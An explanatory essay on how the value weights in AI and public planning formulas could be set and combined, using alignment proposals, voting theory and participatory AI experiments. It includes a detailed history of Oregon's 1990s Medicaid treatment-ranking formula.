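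In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, made the more ambitious proposal that AI should infer and follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". This means, roughly, what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be and "had grown up farther together".

To calculate this, a programmer must decide whose reflection to simulate. Gabriel asks whether the data should include people who are plainly unethical or fanatical. The town would also have to decide whether to include commuters who live elsewhere. The conditions of reflection matter just as much. A resident who spends a month with asthma patients may put 0.6 on clean air, but after a month of caring for a distant parent she may put 0.6 on travel time instead. If she is given both experiences, someone must decide how much of each. David Hume argued that a well-informed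 and logical person can still have any goal, so more information alone won't settle that decision.

The programmer who chooses the people and conditions therefore has much the same power as one who chooses the weights, but residents will find that power harder to notice. The method would be more convincing if the program tried many kinds of reflection and they all favoured the same plan. Even then, residents would have to trust a prediction about what imaginary versions of themselves would say. In *Alignment is social*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2025) criticises the idea of extracting people's values and embedding them in a machine. She wants AI systems to follow the shared norms of human groups and adapt as those norms change.

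### Gabriel on fair principles

Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, thinks we should start by looking for principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, rather than for the correct values. He follows John Rawls in holding that reasonable people will go on disagreeing about morality, so even someone who had found the true theory couldn't convince everyone else by argument. Building that theory into powerful machines would mean imposing it on them. Gabriel discusses three ways to find principles that people can accept as fair.

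One approach Gabriel discusses is to look for an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principle for different reasons. His main example is human rights. These supply limits more readily than weights, because many cultures accept a right not to suffer violence, but there is less support for duties to provide goods and services, which would tell a planner what to aim for. Apparent agreement can also be misleading. Gabriel cites a survey of 84 AI ethics documents that found convergence on principles such as fairness and privacy, but substantial differences over what they mean. Companies had written the largest share of the documents, and Africa and Latin America had little part in them.

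Another approach is Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or position in society. A councillor would choose the weight on clean air without knowing whether she would live beside the road or drive along it. Gabriel suggests that people in this position might oppose large gaps between winners and losers, or even insist that AI benefit the worst-off most. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles* adds that the public can evaluate a principle more easily than a large dataset of individual choices. The weakness is that nobody is actually behind the veil, so someone has to judge what people there would choose.

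The last approach is to add up people's views, or to have them discuss and vote on principles. Gabriel prefers discussion and voting to continuously adding up views, partly because a vote shows that people have actually endorsed a principle. The next section covers the problems with methods of combining views.

In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Geoffrey Keeling develop this into an account of alignment as "the fair treatment of claims". They argue that two common standards for AI, that it should follow human intentions and that it should be helpful, honest and harmless, give too little guidance when several parties want different things. The town's planner could follow the mayor's intentions exactly and still have no answer for the family beside the road. Gabriel and Keeling also think these standards neglect the need to justify an AI system to the people it affects. On their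 account, the right principles are those that fair processes produce, and they can differ between settings.

This is a good reason to reject a weight that a maker or a mayor chose alone. It doesn't settle whether clean air should get 0.4 or 0.6, and people can still dispute which process is fair. Gabriel acknowledges that people would have to decide whom to represent and how to vote, which could lead to a regress. In practice a town can stop the regress by relying on its existing constitution, as it does for taxes, without claiming that the constitution is perfectly fair. Gabriel also wants a process that can correct widespread moral errors, since earlier societies accepted serious injustices as normal.

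### Who can be removed?

The candidates differ most in what residents can do after a bad decision.

| Who sets the weights | Who can remove them | What residents can do about a bad weight |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | The officials who appointed them | Press those officials to replace them |
| Elected officials | Voters | Vote them out, often years later |
| A panel of affected people | Whoever set up the panel | Appeal to that body |
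| The public, by direct vote | Nobody | Campaign for another vote |
| The program's makers | The council, by ending the contract | Press the council, or sue if the makers broke the law |
| Representatives under futarchy | Voters | Vote them out, but not the traders |
| A machine that infers them | Nobody, though officials can switch it off | Press officials to stop using it |

Elected officials have the best claim to the final say on a public body's weights, because residents can vote them out and they can dismiss an expert or drop a supplier. They may still choose unwisely, or neglect a minority that most voters are happy to ignore. Hayek warned that power can be arbitrary even when a majority has granted it, and that limits on power matter more than its source. A published weight that applies to every neighbourhood is a modest limit of this kind, because it stops a council from valuing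 clean air more near its supporters than elsewhere.

### People who cannot take part

Children, foreigners, future people and animals can't vote in the town's elections, although its roads may affect them. *Worldwide AI ethics*, a review of 200 sets of guidelines, found children's rights among the recurring principles. It describes these rights as something for adults to protect, which is different from giving children a say. Children can vote once they grow up, so a ten-year-old with asthma may be able to vote against the same councillors eight years later.

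Foreigners often have a government that can bargain for them, but this helps less when that government is weak or doesn't represent them. Gabriel notes that a strong version of the veil of ignorance, applied globally, would require AI to benefit the world's worst-off people to count as aligned.

Future people have no government, and a planner that learns from living people's preferences will count them only as far as the living care about them. Gabriel expects that concern to weaken for the distant future, and thinks it better to start from the idea that future people matter in their own right. For animals, the philosopher Peter Singer and his co-authors argue in *AI Alignment* that people should prevent harm to animals when they can do so without significant sacrifice, so AI systems should have at least a basic level of concern for animal welfare. Under that standard, a planner choosing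 between two otherwise similar road routes would pick the one that spares a breeding site, but it might still destroy the site to save a lot of money.

A town could appoint a trustee to speak for those who are absent, such as later residents and animals. But she would have to guess what they want. Current officials would also choose her and could replace her if she demanded too much from current residents, and those she represented could not object. The council could give her a fixed term and the power to delay irreversible plans, such as building over the town's only marsh. Later residents and the marsh's animals would have no remedy if the council approved such a plan by mistake, whereas a mistaken delay would make current residents wait.

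## Can many people's weights be combined into one set?

A council that wants its weights to come from residents must find a way to combine weights that differ. Suppose three residents are choosing between plan A, the wide road, which scores (100, 0), and plan C, the centre with few cars, which scores (0, 100). The first resident puts a weight of 0.9 on travel time, and the other two put 0.4 on it. The average is about 0.567, which gives A 56.7 points and C 43.3, so the town builds the road even though two of the three residents prefer C. The median, which is the middle weight when all three are in order, is 0.4. With that weight, C wins by 60 points to 40.

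Both rules are defensible. Averaging the weights gives the same result as adding up the residents' own scores for each plan (170 for A and 130 for C), so it reflects how lopsided the first resident's view is. The median follows the majority. Flanigan and Volić (2026) describe the general result, the median voter theorem, in *The New Mathematics of Democracy*. If everyone's views lie along one line, and people like an option less the further it is from their own position, the median voter's favourite beats every other option in a head-to-head vote. Choosing between the two rules is a value judgement about whether one person's strong view may outweigh two people's milder ones.

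The median is harder to manipulate than the average. If the first resident's true weight were 0.65, the average would be about 0.48 and C would win, but she could get the road by claiming 0.9. With the median, exaggerating would change nothing, because her weight is above the middle either way.

Averages also depend on how the council words its question. Suppose it asks how many points of travel time each resident would give up for one more point of clean air. The first resident answers 0.11 (0.1 divided by 0.9), and the others answer 1.5 (0.6 divided by 0.4). The average answer is 1.04, which makes a point of clean air worth slightly more than a point of travel time, so averaging now selects C even though nobody has changed their mind. The median answer, 1.5, still selects C.

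### A setting that decides the road

Programs that combine people's values often look for the weights closest to everybody's. *Finding Our Moral Values* (Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) describes a family of such rules that differ in one setting, called p. The program takes the distance between a proposed weight and each resident's weight, raises each distance to the power p and adds up the results. It then picks the weight with the lowest total. Two rules in this family give the median and the average of the three residents' weights.

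| Value of p | What the rule minimises | Weight on travel time | Winning plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The total distance | 0.4 (the median) | C |
| 2 | The total of the squared distances | 0.567 (the average) | A |
| Infinity | The largest single distance | 0.65 | A |

The winner changes from C to A when p passes 1.5, so a council that let its software supplier set p would have let the supplier choose the road.

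Abia Alonso and colleagues call the rule with p = 1 utilitarian and the rule with an infinite p Rawlsian. They recommend the Rawlsian rule where a minority needs special care, for example when a town decides whether to replace stairs with ramps. But a high p favours people with unusual weights, who may not be the worst off. Among the three residents, it helps the one who cares least about clean air.

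### Cycles and Arrow's theorem

A median is easy to find with two goals, but adding a third can make it useless. Suppose the town also cares about low cost and is comparing three new plans. The first resident's weights on travel time, clean air and low cost are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The second resident's are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, and the third's are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5.

| Plan | Scores for time, air and cost | First resident's total | Second resident's total | Third resident's total |
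|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel | 100, 50, 0 | 70 | 35 | 45 |
| Car-free centre | 0, 100, 50 | 45 | 70 | 35 |
| Wider road | 50, 0, 100 | 35 | 45 | 70 |

The median weight on every goal is 0.4, so the three medians add up to 1.2. Scaling them so they add up to 1 gives each goal a third of the weight, and all three plans then score 50.

Voting doesn't settle the matter either. Two residents prefer the tunnel to the car-free centre, two prefer the car-free centre to the wider road, and two prefer the wider road to the tunnel. The Marquis de Condorcet described cycles like this in 1785. The result depends on who chooses the order of the votes. If the first vote is between the tunnel and the car-free centre, the tunnel wins and then loses to the wider road. If the first vote is between the tunnel and the wider road, the wider road wins and then loses to the car-free centre.

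In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the problem goes far beyond majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions for a rule that turns people's rankings into one collective ranking:

- The rule works for any combination of rankings.
- It always produces a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking puts it higher.
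- There is no person whose preferences always prevail.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five when there are more than two options.

An election from Flanigan and Volić shows how much can depend on the rule. Call the candidates Adams, Brown, Clark and Davis.

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
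| 1 | Adams | Clark | Brown | Davis |
| 1 | Adams | Clark | Davis | Brown |
| 4 | Clark | Adams | Brown | Davis |
| 5 | Brown | Davis | Adams | Clark |

Adams beats each of the other candidates in a head-to-head vote. Brown beats Adams by 20 points to 19 under the Borda count, which awards 3 points for a first place, 2 for a second and 1 for a third. Clark wins under instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly removes the candidate with the fewest first places and transfers those votes to the voters' next choices.

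The Borda count breaks the last of Arrow's conditions. Suppose Brown's five supporters move Davis from second place to last. Adams now beats Brown by 24 points to 20, even though none of the eleven voters has changed their mind about which of the two they prefer.

Arrow's theorem shows that such trouble is possible, not that it is common. Flanigan and Volić report that instant-runoff voting and head-to-head methods pick the same winner more than 99 per cent of the time in a database of about 3,000 real elections from the United States, Scotland and Australia. They acknowledge that voters and candidates might have behaved differently under another rule. Residents weighing several goals may also disagree in more ways than voters choosing among politicians.

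Arrow's rules use only rankings, not how strongly people feel, because he thought it made "no sense to add the utility of one individual" to that of another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, rules can escape the theorem if people give grades, or if the rule can compare how much each person gains. Adding up the residents' totals is one such rule. It can't produce a cycle, respects unanimity and has no dictator. As long as the engineers keep their scales fixed, it also compares two plans using only the totals for those two. In the tunnel example, it gives a three-way tie at 150 points.

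This escape assumes that a point means the same for every resident. Each resident's weights must add up to 1, so a parent whose child has asthma has no more influence than somebody who hardly cares which plan wins. The council might think equal influence is fair, but that would be a moral decision, since no one has measured how much each resident stands to gain.

### Harsanyi's weighted sum

The best-known argument for adding people's gains together comes from the economist John Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Harsanyi measures the strength of a person's preferences by the gambles they would accept. Suppose a resident rates her favourite plan 1 and her least favourite 0. If she would be equally happy with plan B for certain or a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of her favourite and a 60 per cent chance of her least favourite,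 her utility for plan B is 0.4.

Mongin (1994) states the theorem compactly. Suppose every person's choices among gambles follow the standard rules of expected utility, and so do the planner's. Suppose also that the planner is indifferent between two options whenever everyone else is. The planner's score must then have the form

score = a1 × u1 + a2 × u2 + … + b

where u1 is the first person's utility, a1 is the weight on that person, and b is a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. These weights apply to people, not to goals such as clean air. If the planner must also prefer any option that is better for someone and worse for nobody, every weight is positive. A council that accepts these conditions can't multiply people's utilities together or look only at the worst-off person.

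The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Suppose a driver has a utility of 1 for plan A and 0 for plan C, and her neighbour has the reverse. Equal weights give a tie, and any extra weight on the neighbour makes C win. Their choices between gambles show how each ranks risks, but not whether the driver has as much at stake as the neighbour. An analyst could stretch the driver's scale to 0 to 10 and divide her weight by 10 without changing any decision. Mononen explains in *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that this is why the weights can't be separated from the utilities, and shows that they often can be under other theories of how people handle risk. Even then, a council would know only which weights a set of choices implied, and would still have to ask whether they were fair.

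In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves agrees that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism. But she defends him against a different objection, from Amartya Sen and John Weymark, that utilities based on gambles may not measure well-being. She argues that "well-being" had no exact numerical meaning before decision theory, so the dispute is largely about words.

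Critics also question the conditions themselves. Suppose the two families in the earlier example have equally strong claims to the only vacant flat. Under Harsanyi's formula with equal weights, giving it to the first family, giving it to the second and tossing a coin all get the same score. Many people think the coin toss is fairer, which means they must reject at least one of the conditions.

### One agent for each group

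In *AI-Mediated Explainable Regulation for Justice*, Hofweber, Sudmann and Pournaras (2026) propose a system that would make the choice of aggregation rule explicit. They focus on regulation, where officials fill in the details a law leaves open. The US Clean Air Act, for example, sets broad goals, and regulators decide how much economic cost to accept for less pollution. Hofweber and colleagues argue that these decisions are hard for the public to follow, slow to change and too open to pressure from well-organised industries.

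In their design, a separate AI agent represents each group with a stake in the decision. It learns what the group prefers from choices or rankings that members submit, perhaps through a phone app. A published rule combines the agents' preferences into a recommendation. The regulator may reject it, but might then have to publish the reasons. If the facts or the public's values change, the system recalculates and alerts the regulator if the old decision no longer follows from them. Hofweber and colleagues don't want a single language model to decide, because nobody could tell whether the reasons it gave had produced its answer.

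They want the rule to depend on which value the decision should serve. In their example, a government must either put polluting power plants in one neighbourhood or spread them across several. Majority voting favours the majority, so everyone who lives elsewhere can vote to put all the plants in that one neighbourhood. Counting votes in proportion to how badly the decision would affect each voter favours fairness, because it gives the neighbourhood more influence, possibly enough to prevent this.

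The second rule may still not protect the neighbourhood. Suppose there are ten plants and ten neighbourhoods of 1,000 people, and each plant does one unit of harm to everyone in its neighbourhood. Compared with placing one plant in each neighbourhood, putting all ten in one does 9 more units of harm to each of its 1,000 residents and 1 unit less to each of the other 9,000 people. The weighted vote is a tie, at 9,000 on each side. Spreading the plants out wins only if harm rises faster than the number of plants, for example because the tenth plant makes the air dangerous to breathe. The rule therefore requires an estimate of each person's harm on a common scale, the comparison that Harsanyi's theorem left open.

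Hofweber and colleagues say that nobody has built such a system for regulation. They expect its recommendations to be easy to explain because the rule and the preferences would be public. That is plausible for the final calculation, but an agent that misunderstood its group would report the wrong preferences as the group's own. Somebody must also decide which groups get an agent. If all agents counted equally, five agents for different industries would outvote one for all the residents.

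It also matters who chooses the rule for combining weights. Hofweber and colleagues tie the rule to the values behind the law, but a law on clean air may not specify whether the majority or the worst affected should prevail. A regulator who could see the result under every rule before choosing one could pick the rule that gives the result they want. Elected officials could prevent this by fixing the rule before anyone runs the program. The system should also report whether another rule would have changed the recommendation.

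### Two earlier experiments

A Pittsburgh charity that matches donated food with organisations that can use it tried a similar idea on a small scale. In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues helped the charity's staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations build models of how they would allocate donations. Some participants compared pairs of possible recipients so that a program could learn their priorities, such as short journeys or helping poor areas. Others wrote scoring rules themselves. For each donation, the models ranked the possible recipients, and a Borda count combined the rankings into recommendations for a human dispatcher.

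The formula could not determine how much each group's vote should count, so the participants still had to decide that themselves, and they gave the charity's staff the largest share. When the researchers tested the system on past donations, it sent more food to places in greater need without making journeys longer. But everyone involved wanted the charity to succeed, which is a much easier starting point than a dispute between drivers and families who live beside a road.

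In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Raphael Koster and colleagues asked people to vote on results instead of asking them for weights. Groups of four players received unequal sums of money and chose how much to put into a common fund, which grew by 60 per cent before a program shared it out. The program had learned from simulated players which ways of sharing would win the most votes. It paid people largely according to the share of their own money they contributed, so a poor player who gave everything did well. Most real players preferred this to the standard schemes the researchers tested it against, including equal shares. But the researchers had already chosen majority support as the objective, which does not protect players who are outvoted.

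### Estimating what residents value

Few residents will build a model of their own priorities, so researchers have tried to estimate those priorities. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) used a 2020 survey of 1,376 people about energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. Each person divided 100 points among six policies and could explain the choice in writing. In total, 876 people wrote 3,229 explanations, which the researchers used to rank five values for each person: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination.

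The results depended heavily on which data the estimate used. Leadership had the lowest average rank when Liscio and colleagues used only the points, but the highest when they counted how often people mentioned each value in writing. The method based on points also put cost-effectiveness first, or joint first, for every person, because the researchers' starting table treated it as relevant to all six policies, so every point anybody spent counted towards it.

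The researchers also tried combining the two sources, giving priority to the written explanations when they conflicted with the points. To test the methods, two people familiar with the survey read the answers and judged which of two values mattered more to each participant. They agreed on only 122 of the 269 comparisons they both made, or 45 per cent. On those 122, the combined method matched their judgement 2.64 times as often as points alone, but only slightly more often than explanations alone.

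These results suggest that a planner should ask people for their reasons as well as their choices. They don't show that the estimates are right, because nobody checked them with the participants. Liscio and colleagues propose having a program go back to people whose choices and reasons conflict. When they simulated this with existing data, it worked no better than picking people at random.

### Several agreements instead of one

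Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, use the estimated values of the same 876 people to ask whether a group needs a single set of weights. Their program gives each person a tolerance, which limits how far an agreement may move from that person's own values. In each round, it moves each person's values towards those of others within their tolerance, while also pulling them back towards the person's original values. It cuts the link between people whose values are too far apart. Those who stay linked end up with the same weights.

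The smallest tolerance produced 45 groups, many of them containing one person. Larger tolerances produced 8 groups, then 3, then 1. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues preferred the version with 8, in which the average distance between members' weights was 0.08, compared with 0.25 when everyone was in one group. One group's favourite policy was for the municipality to become a sustainable energy provider for the whole country, which another group ranked last.

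The researchers also compared their groups with an older method that finds one consensus for everyone. Its utilitarian version left some people very far from the consensus. Its egalitarian version avoided this but left most people further from the agreed values than the groups did.

Part of this improvement comes from how it is measured. The researchers count people as better off when an agreement is closer to their own values, so 876 groups of one would get a perfect score. They also set the tolerances from the distances between participants, without asking anyone how far they would compromise. The method also leaves the municipality with eight sets of weights. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest different policies for different areas, which would work only if people with similar values live near one another.

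Participatory budgeting makes disagreement easier to handle, because a town can split a budget but not a road. Under the method of equal shares, each voter controls an equal part of the money, and a project goes ahead if its supporters can pay for it from their parts. With £100,000 and 1,000 voters, 300 families beside the road could fund a £30,000 barrier of trees even if the other 700 voters wanted something else. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) builds on this method and involves citizens in designing the algorithm as well as in voting and evaluating projects.

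Abia Alonso and colleagues describe another approach, in which Serramia and others balance the votes against an estimate of what all citizens value. They report that the resulting budgets satisfy both voters and non-voters well. This could correct for low turnout, but a project with enough votes might lose its funding because of a program's estimates about people who didn't vote.

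## How have public bodies set the weights in formulas they used?

In 1989 the US state of Oregon set out to rank medical treatments by a formula, as the town is trying to do for roads. It would decide openly how much each goal counted and pay for as many treatments as it could afford. The state has been revising its weights ever since, and its records show who chose them and how people reacted to the results.

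Oregon's plan concerned Medicaid, the health programme for poor Americans that the federal and state governments fund jointly. States usually keep Medicaid within budget by limiting who qualifies. In Oregon, a family on welfare generally qualified only if its income was below half the federal poverty level. A new law would extend Medicaid to every legal resident below the poverty level, and the state would pay for this by covering fewer treatments.

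In *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon*, DiPrete and Coffman, two officials who worked on the plan, write that the law assigned an independent commission to rank all treatments from most to least important. The legislature would decide how much to spend, and therefore how far down the list the state would pay for treatments, but it could not change the order. The commission had eleven volunteer members: five doctors, a public health nurse, a social worker and four consumers of health care.

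### The formula of 1990

The commission began with a formula for value for money:

priority number = C / (NB × D)

C is the cost of a treatment in dollars, D is the number of years its benefit lasts, and NB is the net benefit, the average improvement in a patient's quality of life. Treatments with the lowest numbers went to the top of the list.

To estimate the net benefit, groups of doctors and other practitioners judged how likely patients were, with and without treatment, to be dead, fully healthy or somewhere in between after five years. The weights came from a telephone survey in which interviewers asked 1,001 Oregonians to imagine living permanently with various symptoms and limitations and to rate each from 0, "as bad as death", to 100, good health. With perfect health valued at 1, needing a walker or a wheelchair lowered the value by 0.373 on average, trouble learning or thinking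 clearly by 0.367, trouble with drugs or alcohol by 0.455, and wearing glasses by 0.055.

In 1992, the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions, worked through the example of surgery for long-lasting inflammation of the middle ear. Terdal (2024) reproduces it in *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*.

| Patient's state after five years | Value of that state | Chance without surgery | Chance with surgery |
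|---|---|---|---|
| Dead | 0 | 15% | 1% |
| Trouble learning and limited recreation | 0.571 | 25% | 5% |
| Ear pain or trouble hearing | 0.783 | 10% | 3% |
| Perfect health | 1 | 50% | 91% |
| Average value | | 0.721 | 0.962 |

The net benefit is 0.241, the difference between the two averages. It lasts 69 years because the typical patient is a young child, so the surgery adds about 16.6 years of healthy life (0.241 × 69), which economists call quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. The surgery costs $1,500, or about $90 per QALY.

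The practitioners' estimates matter more in this calculation than the survey weights, although the weights are the more obvious place for values to enter. The practitioners judged that 15 per cent of untreated patients would die within five years. If only 1 per cent died and the other 14 per cent stayed healthy, the net benefit would fall to 0.101 and each healthy year would cost about $215. Many of the commission's outcome figures were judgements like this, because it found few conclusive studies of what treatments achieve.

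The division in the formula also gives cost a weight. Halving the price of a treatment improves its rank exactly as much as doubling its benefit. A commissioner who thought benefit should matter more than price would have had to change the formula, because different survey answers would not have altered this balance.

### Why the commission rejected its own list

The commission released a list based on this formula in May 1990 and then abandoned it. According to DiPrete and Coffman, the order conflicted with the judgement of every commissioner, whether doctor or layperson. Cheap and very effective treatments for minor problems, such as teeth pushed out of line by thumb-sucking, ranked above moderately effective treatments for very serious conditions. *Revising a priority list based on cost-effectiveness* (Baron and Ubel, 2001) reports that surgery for appendicitis ranked about the same as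 dental caps for exposed tooth pulp.

Baron and Ubel illustrate the arithmetic behind such results by comparing a $100 treatment that adds a hundredth of a healthy year with a $10,000 treatment that adds a whole one. Each costs $10,000 per healthy year, so the formula ranks them equally. If the cheaper treatment cost $90, it would rank higher. The formula counts a small benefit to a hundred people as equal to a large benefit to one, and many people reject that when the one person would otherwise die.

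People still disagree about why the list failed. David Hadorn, a doctor whose own system for classifying treatments the commission had studied, blamed the decision to rank treatments by value for money. He thought this ignored the "rule of rescue", the wish to save people in immediate danger even at high cost. DiPrete and Coffman similarly conclude that the formula could show the cost of remedying a condition but not the importance of treating it.

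Other experts blamed the data, and there is good evidence for their view. Tengs, Meyer and colleagues (1996), in *Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness*, compared Oregon's lists with published estimates of value for money. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and 0 when they are unrelated, was −0.08 for the 1990 list and 0.39 for the 1991 list, which the commission made after dropping the formula. The 1990 list was supposed to rank treatments by value for money but did not follow the published estimates at all, so its failure is a poor test of that principle.

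Baron and Ubel tested another explanation, that people pay less attention to cost when they look at a finished list than when they supply numbers for it. They showed 70 people online the costs of 16 treatments and asked them to rate each treatment's value. A program then ranked the treatments by each person's own ratings, so the order did not reflect anyone else's values, but 47 of the 70 wanted to change it. They tended to move up treatments with large benefits and high costs, although the list showed the same costs as before. The tendency was weak, with an average correlation of 0.11 between a treatment's cost and the wish to move it up.

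Baron and Ubel describe an older experiment that found a stronger version of the same conflict. One road safety programme would save 100 lives for $55 million, and another would save 30 lives for $12 million. Most people chose the first. When similar people had to say how many lives the first programme must save to be as good as the second, they usually gave a number above 100, which implies that the second is better.

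This complicates the dispute between Frisch and Lindblom over whether people should state weights in advance or choose between actual policies. Similar people can give different weights depending on which kind of question they are asked, so a commissioner who reorders a list may be correcting a bad formula or may be overlooking the treatments that the change would displace. The commission could have checked by showing commissioners what each change would displace, for example that moving one operation up the list meant 100 people went without a smaller treatment. A commissioner who still wanted the change would at least have considered that loss.

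### Seventeen categories and many changes by hand

The commission's next method started with the importance of the problem instead of its cost. The Oregon Health Services Commission's *Prioritization of Health Services* (1991) describes how members sorted treatments into 17 categories, such as maternity care, preventive care for children and infertility services, and then ranked the categories.

Each commissioner gave a weight from 0 to 100 to each of three considerations: a category's value to society, its value to a person who might need it, and whether it was essential to basic health care. The commissioner then scored every category from 1 to 10 on each consideration. A category's total was the sum of its scores, each multiplied by the commissioner's weight for that consideration. In the report's example, a commissioner might give infertility services 10 for value to the individual, 2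 for value to society and 1 for being essential. With invented weights of 20, 50 and 80 respectively, the total would be 10 × 20 + 2 × 50 + 1 × 80 = 380, out of a possible 1,500. Swapping the 20 and the 80 would raise it to 920. The commissioners compared their scores, argued about large differences and could change their answers before staff averaged the results.

Ordinary residents influenced this step only indirectly. Volunteers ran 47 community meetings, which produced 13 values, including prevention, equity, length of life and personal responsibility. Nobody at the meetings ranked the values or gave them numbers. The commissioners grouped the 13 under their three considerations and chose the weights themselves. More than 1,500 people attended a further 12 public hearings, but about a third of those who testified worked in health care.

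Within each category, the commission ranked treatments by net benefit, without considering cost. The members then went through the list line by line and moved treatments whose positions seemed unreasonable, given the effect on public health, the number of people with the condition, the cost and what would happen without treatment. They also moved treatments that prevent a severe condition above treatments for that condition.

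The final list of 1991 had 709 pairs of conditions and treatments. Medical treatment for bacterial pneumonia came first, and life support for babies born without most of their brain came last. The legislature voted enough money to cover the first 587. Ear surgery of the kind in the example was number 355, among those funded.

It is hard to say how much the published method determined this order. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Evaluation of the Oregon Medicaid Proposal* (1992) found that net benefit had surprisingly little effect on the final positions, although the commission had described it as second in importance only to the ranking of categories. It also found that cost was not a major factor, since more than half of the expensive treatments were in the top half of the list. A resident could read the survey weights and category scores and still not know why one treatment ranked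 above another, because a commissioner might have moved one of them.

### Who the plan left out

Some of the strongest early criticism of Oregon's plan was about which services were exempt from the ranking, a problem that changing the survey weights could not fix. Education Week's *Child Advocates Take Aim at Ore. Health-Care Plan* (1990) reported that the ranking excluded services for elderly and disabled people, which took more than two thirds of the state's Medicaid budget. Poor women and children could therefore lose treatments to pay for newly admitted patients. The legislature responded in 1991 by voting to include the exempt groups from 1993.

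The commission had already dropped its 1990 formula and was relying heavily on its members' judgement when the Los Angeles Times (1991) asked whether it was moral to ration health care with "such a rote formula". That description fitted the abandoned list better than the 1991 list. Critics of the 1991 list had more reason to complain that it contained too many decisions no formula could explain.

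### The federal objection to the survey weights

Oregon needed federal permission to change its programme, and in August 1992 the Department of Health and Human Services refused. In a letter that Terdal also reproduces, the department said the list was based in substantial part on the premise that a disabled person's life was worth less than another person's. The Americans with Disabilities Act, a civil rights law that had come into force the month before, did not allow this.

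The wheelchair weight is an example of what the department meant. A treatment that saves a dying patient and restores full health has a net benefit of 1. A treatment that saves a dying patient who will then need a wheelchair has a net benefit of 1 − 0.373 = 0.627. If the two treatments cost the same and their benefits last equally long, a healthy year from the second costs about 1.6 times as much under the 1990 formula. The second treatment would rank lower solely because of how survey respondents felt about wheelchairs.

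Many of those respondents had never used one. The department cited research showing that people without a disability consistently underrate the lives of people who have it. In the commission's own survey, people who had experienced a problem also rated it as less severe than people who had not.

Oregon's lawyers replied that the survey had only a limited effect. The department answered with the state's own statistics, which showed that replacing every survey value with 0.5 would move more than 120 of the 709 treatments by at least 30 places, more than 50 of them by at least 50 places, and one by 161. These figures measure movement anywhere on the list, but a patient would notice a move only if it crossed the line at 587. The Office of Technology Assessment, in *OTA Releases Evaluation of the Oregon Medicaid Proposal* (1992), disagreed with the department and did not consider the list as a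 whole discriminatory with the line at that point.

The department had a stronger case on liver transplants. Oregon ranked transplants for cirrhosis caused by alcohol at 690, below the line, and transplants for other cirrhosis at 366. The department found no medical reason for the difference. It suggested that Oregon could follow Medicare, the federal programme for older people, which paid for a transplant for alcoholic cirrhosis if the patient had enough support to stay in alcohol treatment.

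Using disabled people's own ratings would have answered part of the objection but created another problem. If wheelchair users rated their condition as a loss of 0.1, saving the life of someone who would need a wheelchair would count for 0.9. But a treatment that restored a wheelchair user's ability to walk would count for 0.1 instead of 0.373, and would rank lower on the list. A formula that uses a single number for quality of life cannot count every life as equally worth saving and also give full credit for curing a disability. Separate rules for saving lives and for improving them could do both, but somebody would then have to decide how much weight to give each.

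### Removing the weights did not remove the judgements

The department told Oregon to redo the ranking without the telephone survey. It also objected to changes the commissioners themselves had made based on "quality of life" or "ability to function". DiPrete and Coffman recall that Oregon could then consider only whether a treatment prevents death and what it costs. The department's letter, though, allowed any neutral factor that did not take disability into account.

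The *2006 Biennial Review of the Prioritized List* describes the method behind the list that finally took effect in February 1994. A computer sorted the treatments by whether they prevented death and by cost. The commissioners then moved about 75 per cent of the lines by hand.

Many treatments needed moving because sorting by survival left out other benefits. Hip replacements, for example, seldom prevent death, but they relieve pain and help people walk. The commissioners used their own judgement to account for such benefits. DiPrete and Coffman acknowledge that this judgement became more important after the survey was dropped, and say that many of the public's values reached the final list through it.

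The federal department had good reason to reject the survey weights, but its decision replaced much of that published set with unstated weights, which were harder to examine. A lawyer had used the published figure of 0.373 to show exactly how the list treated wheelchair users. After 1992, a disabled resident who suspected the same bias would have had to infer it from hundreds of changes made by hand.

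### New weights in 2006

In 2006 the commission tried again to put its priorities into a formula. It reduced the 17 categories to nine, and the Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritization Methodology* (2013) lists the weight given to each.

| Category | Weight |
|---|---|
| Maternity and newborn care | 100 |
| Prevention and early detection | 95 |
| Management of chronic disease | 75 |
| Reproductive services | 70 |
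| Comfort care for dying patients | 65 |
| Fatal conditions, treatment aims to modify or cure | 40 |
| Nonfatal conditions, treatment aims to modify or cure | 20 |
| Conditions that clear up by themselves | 5 |
| Care with little or no effect | 1 |

For each treatment, the commission gives 0 to 10 points for its effect on the patient's healthy life, and 0 to 5 points each for the suffering involved, the effects on other people and the vulnerability of the patients. In the two categories for modifying or curing a condition, it also gives 0 to 5 points for preventing complications. It multiplies the sum by the category weight, by a score from 0 to 5 for effectiveness, and by the share of cases that need medical care. It uses cost only to rank treatments with equal scores.

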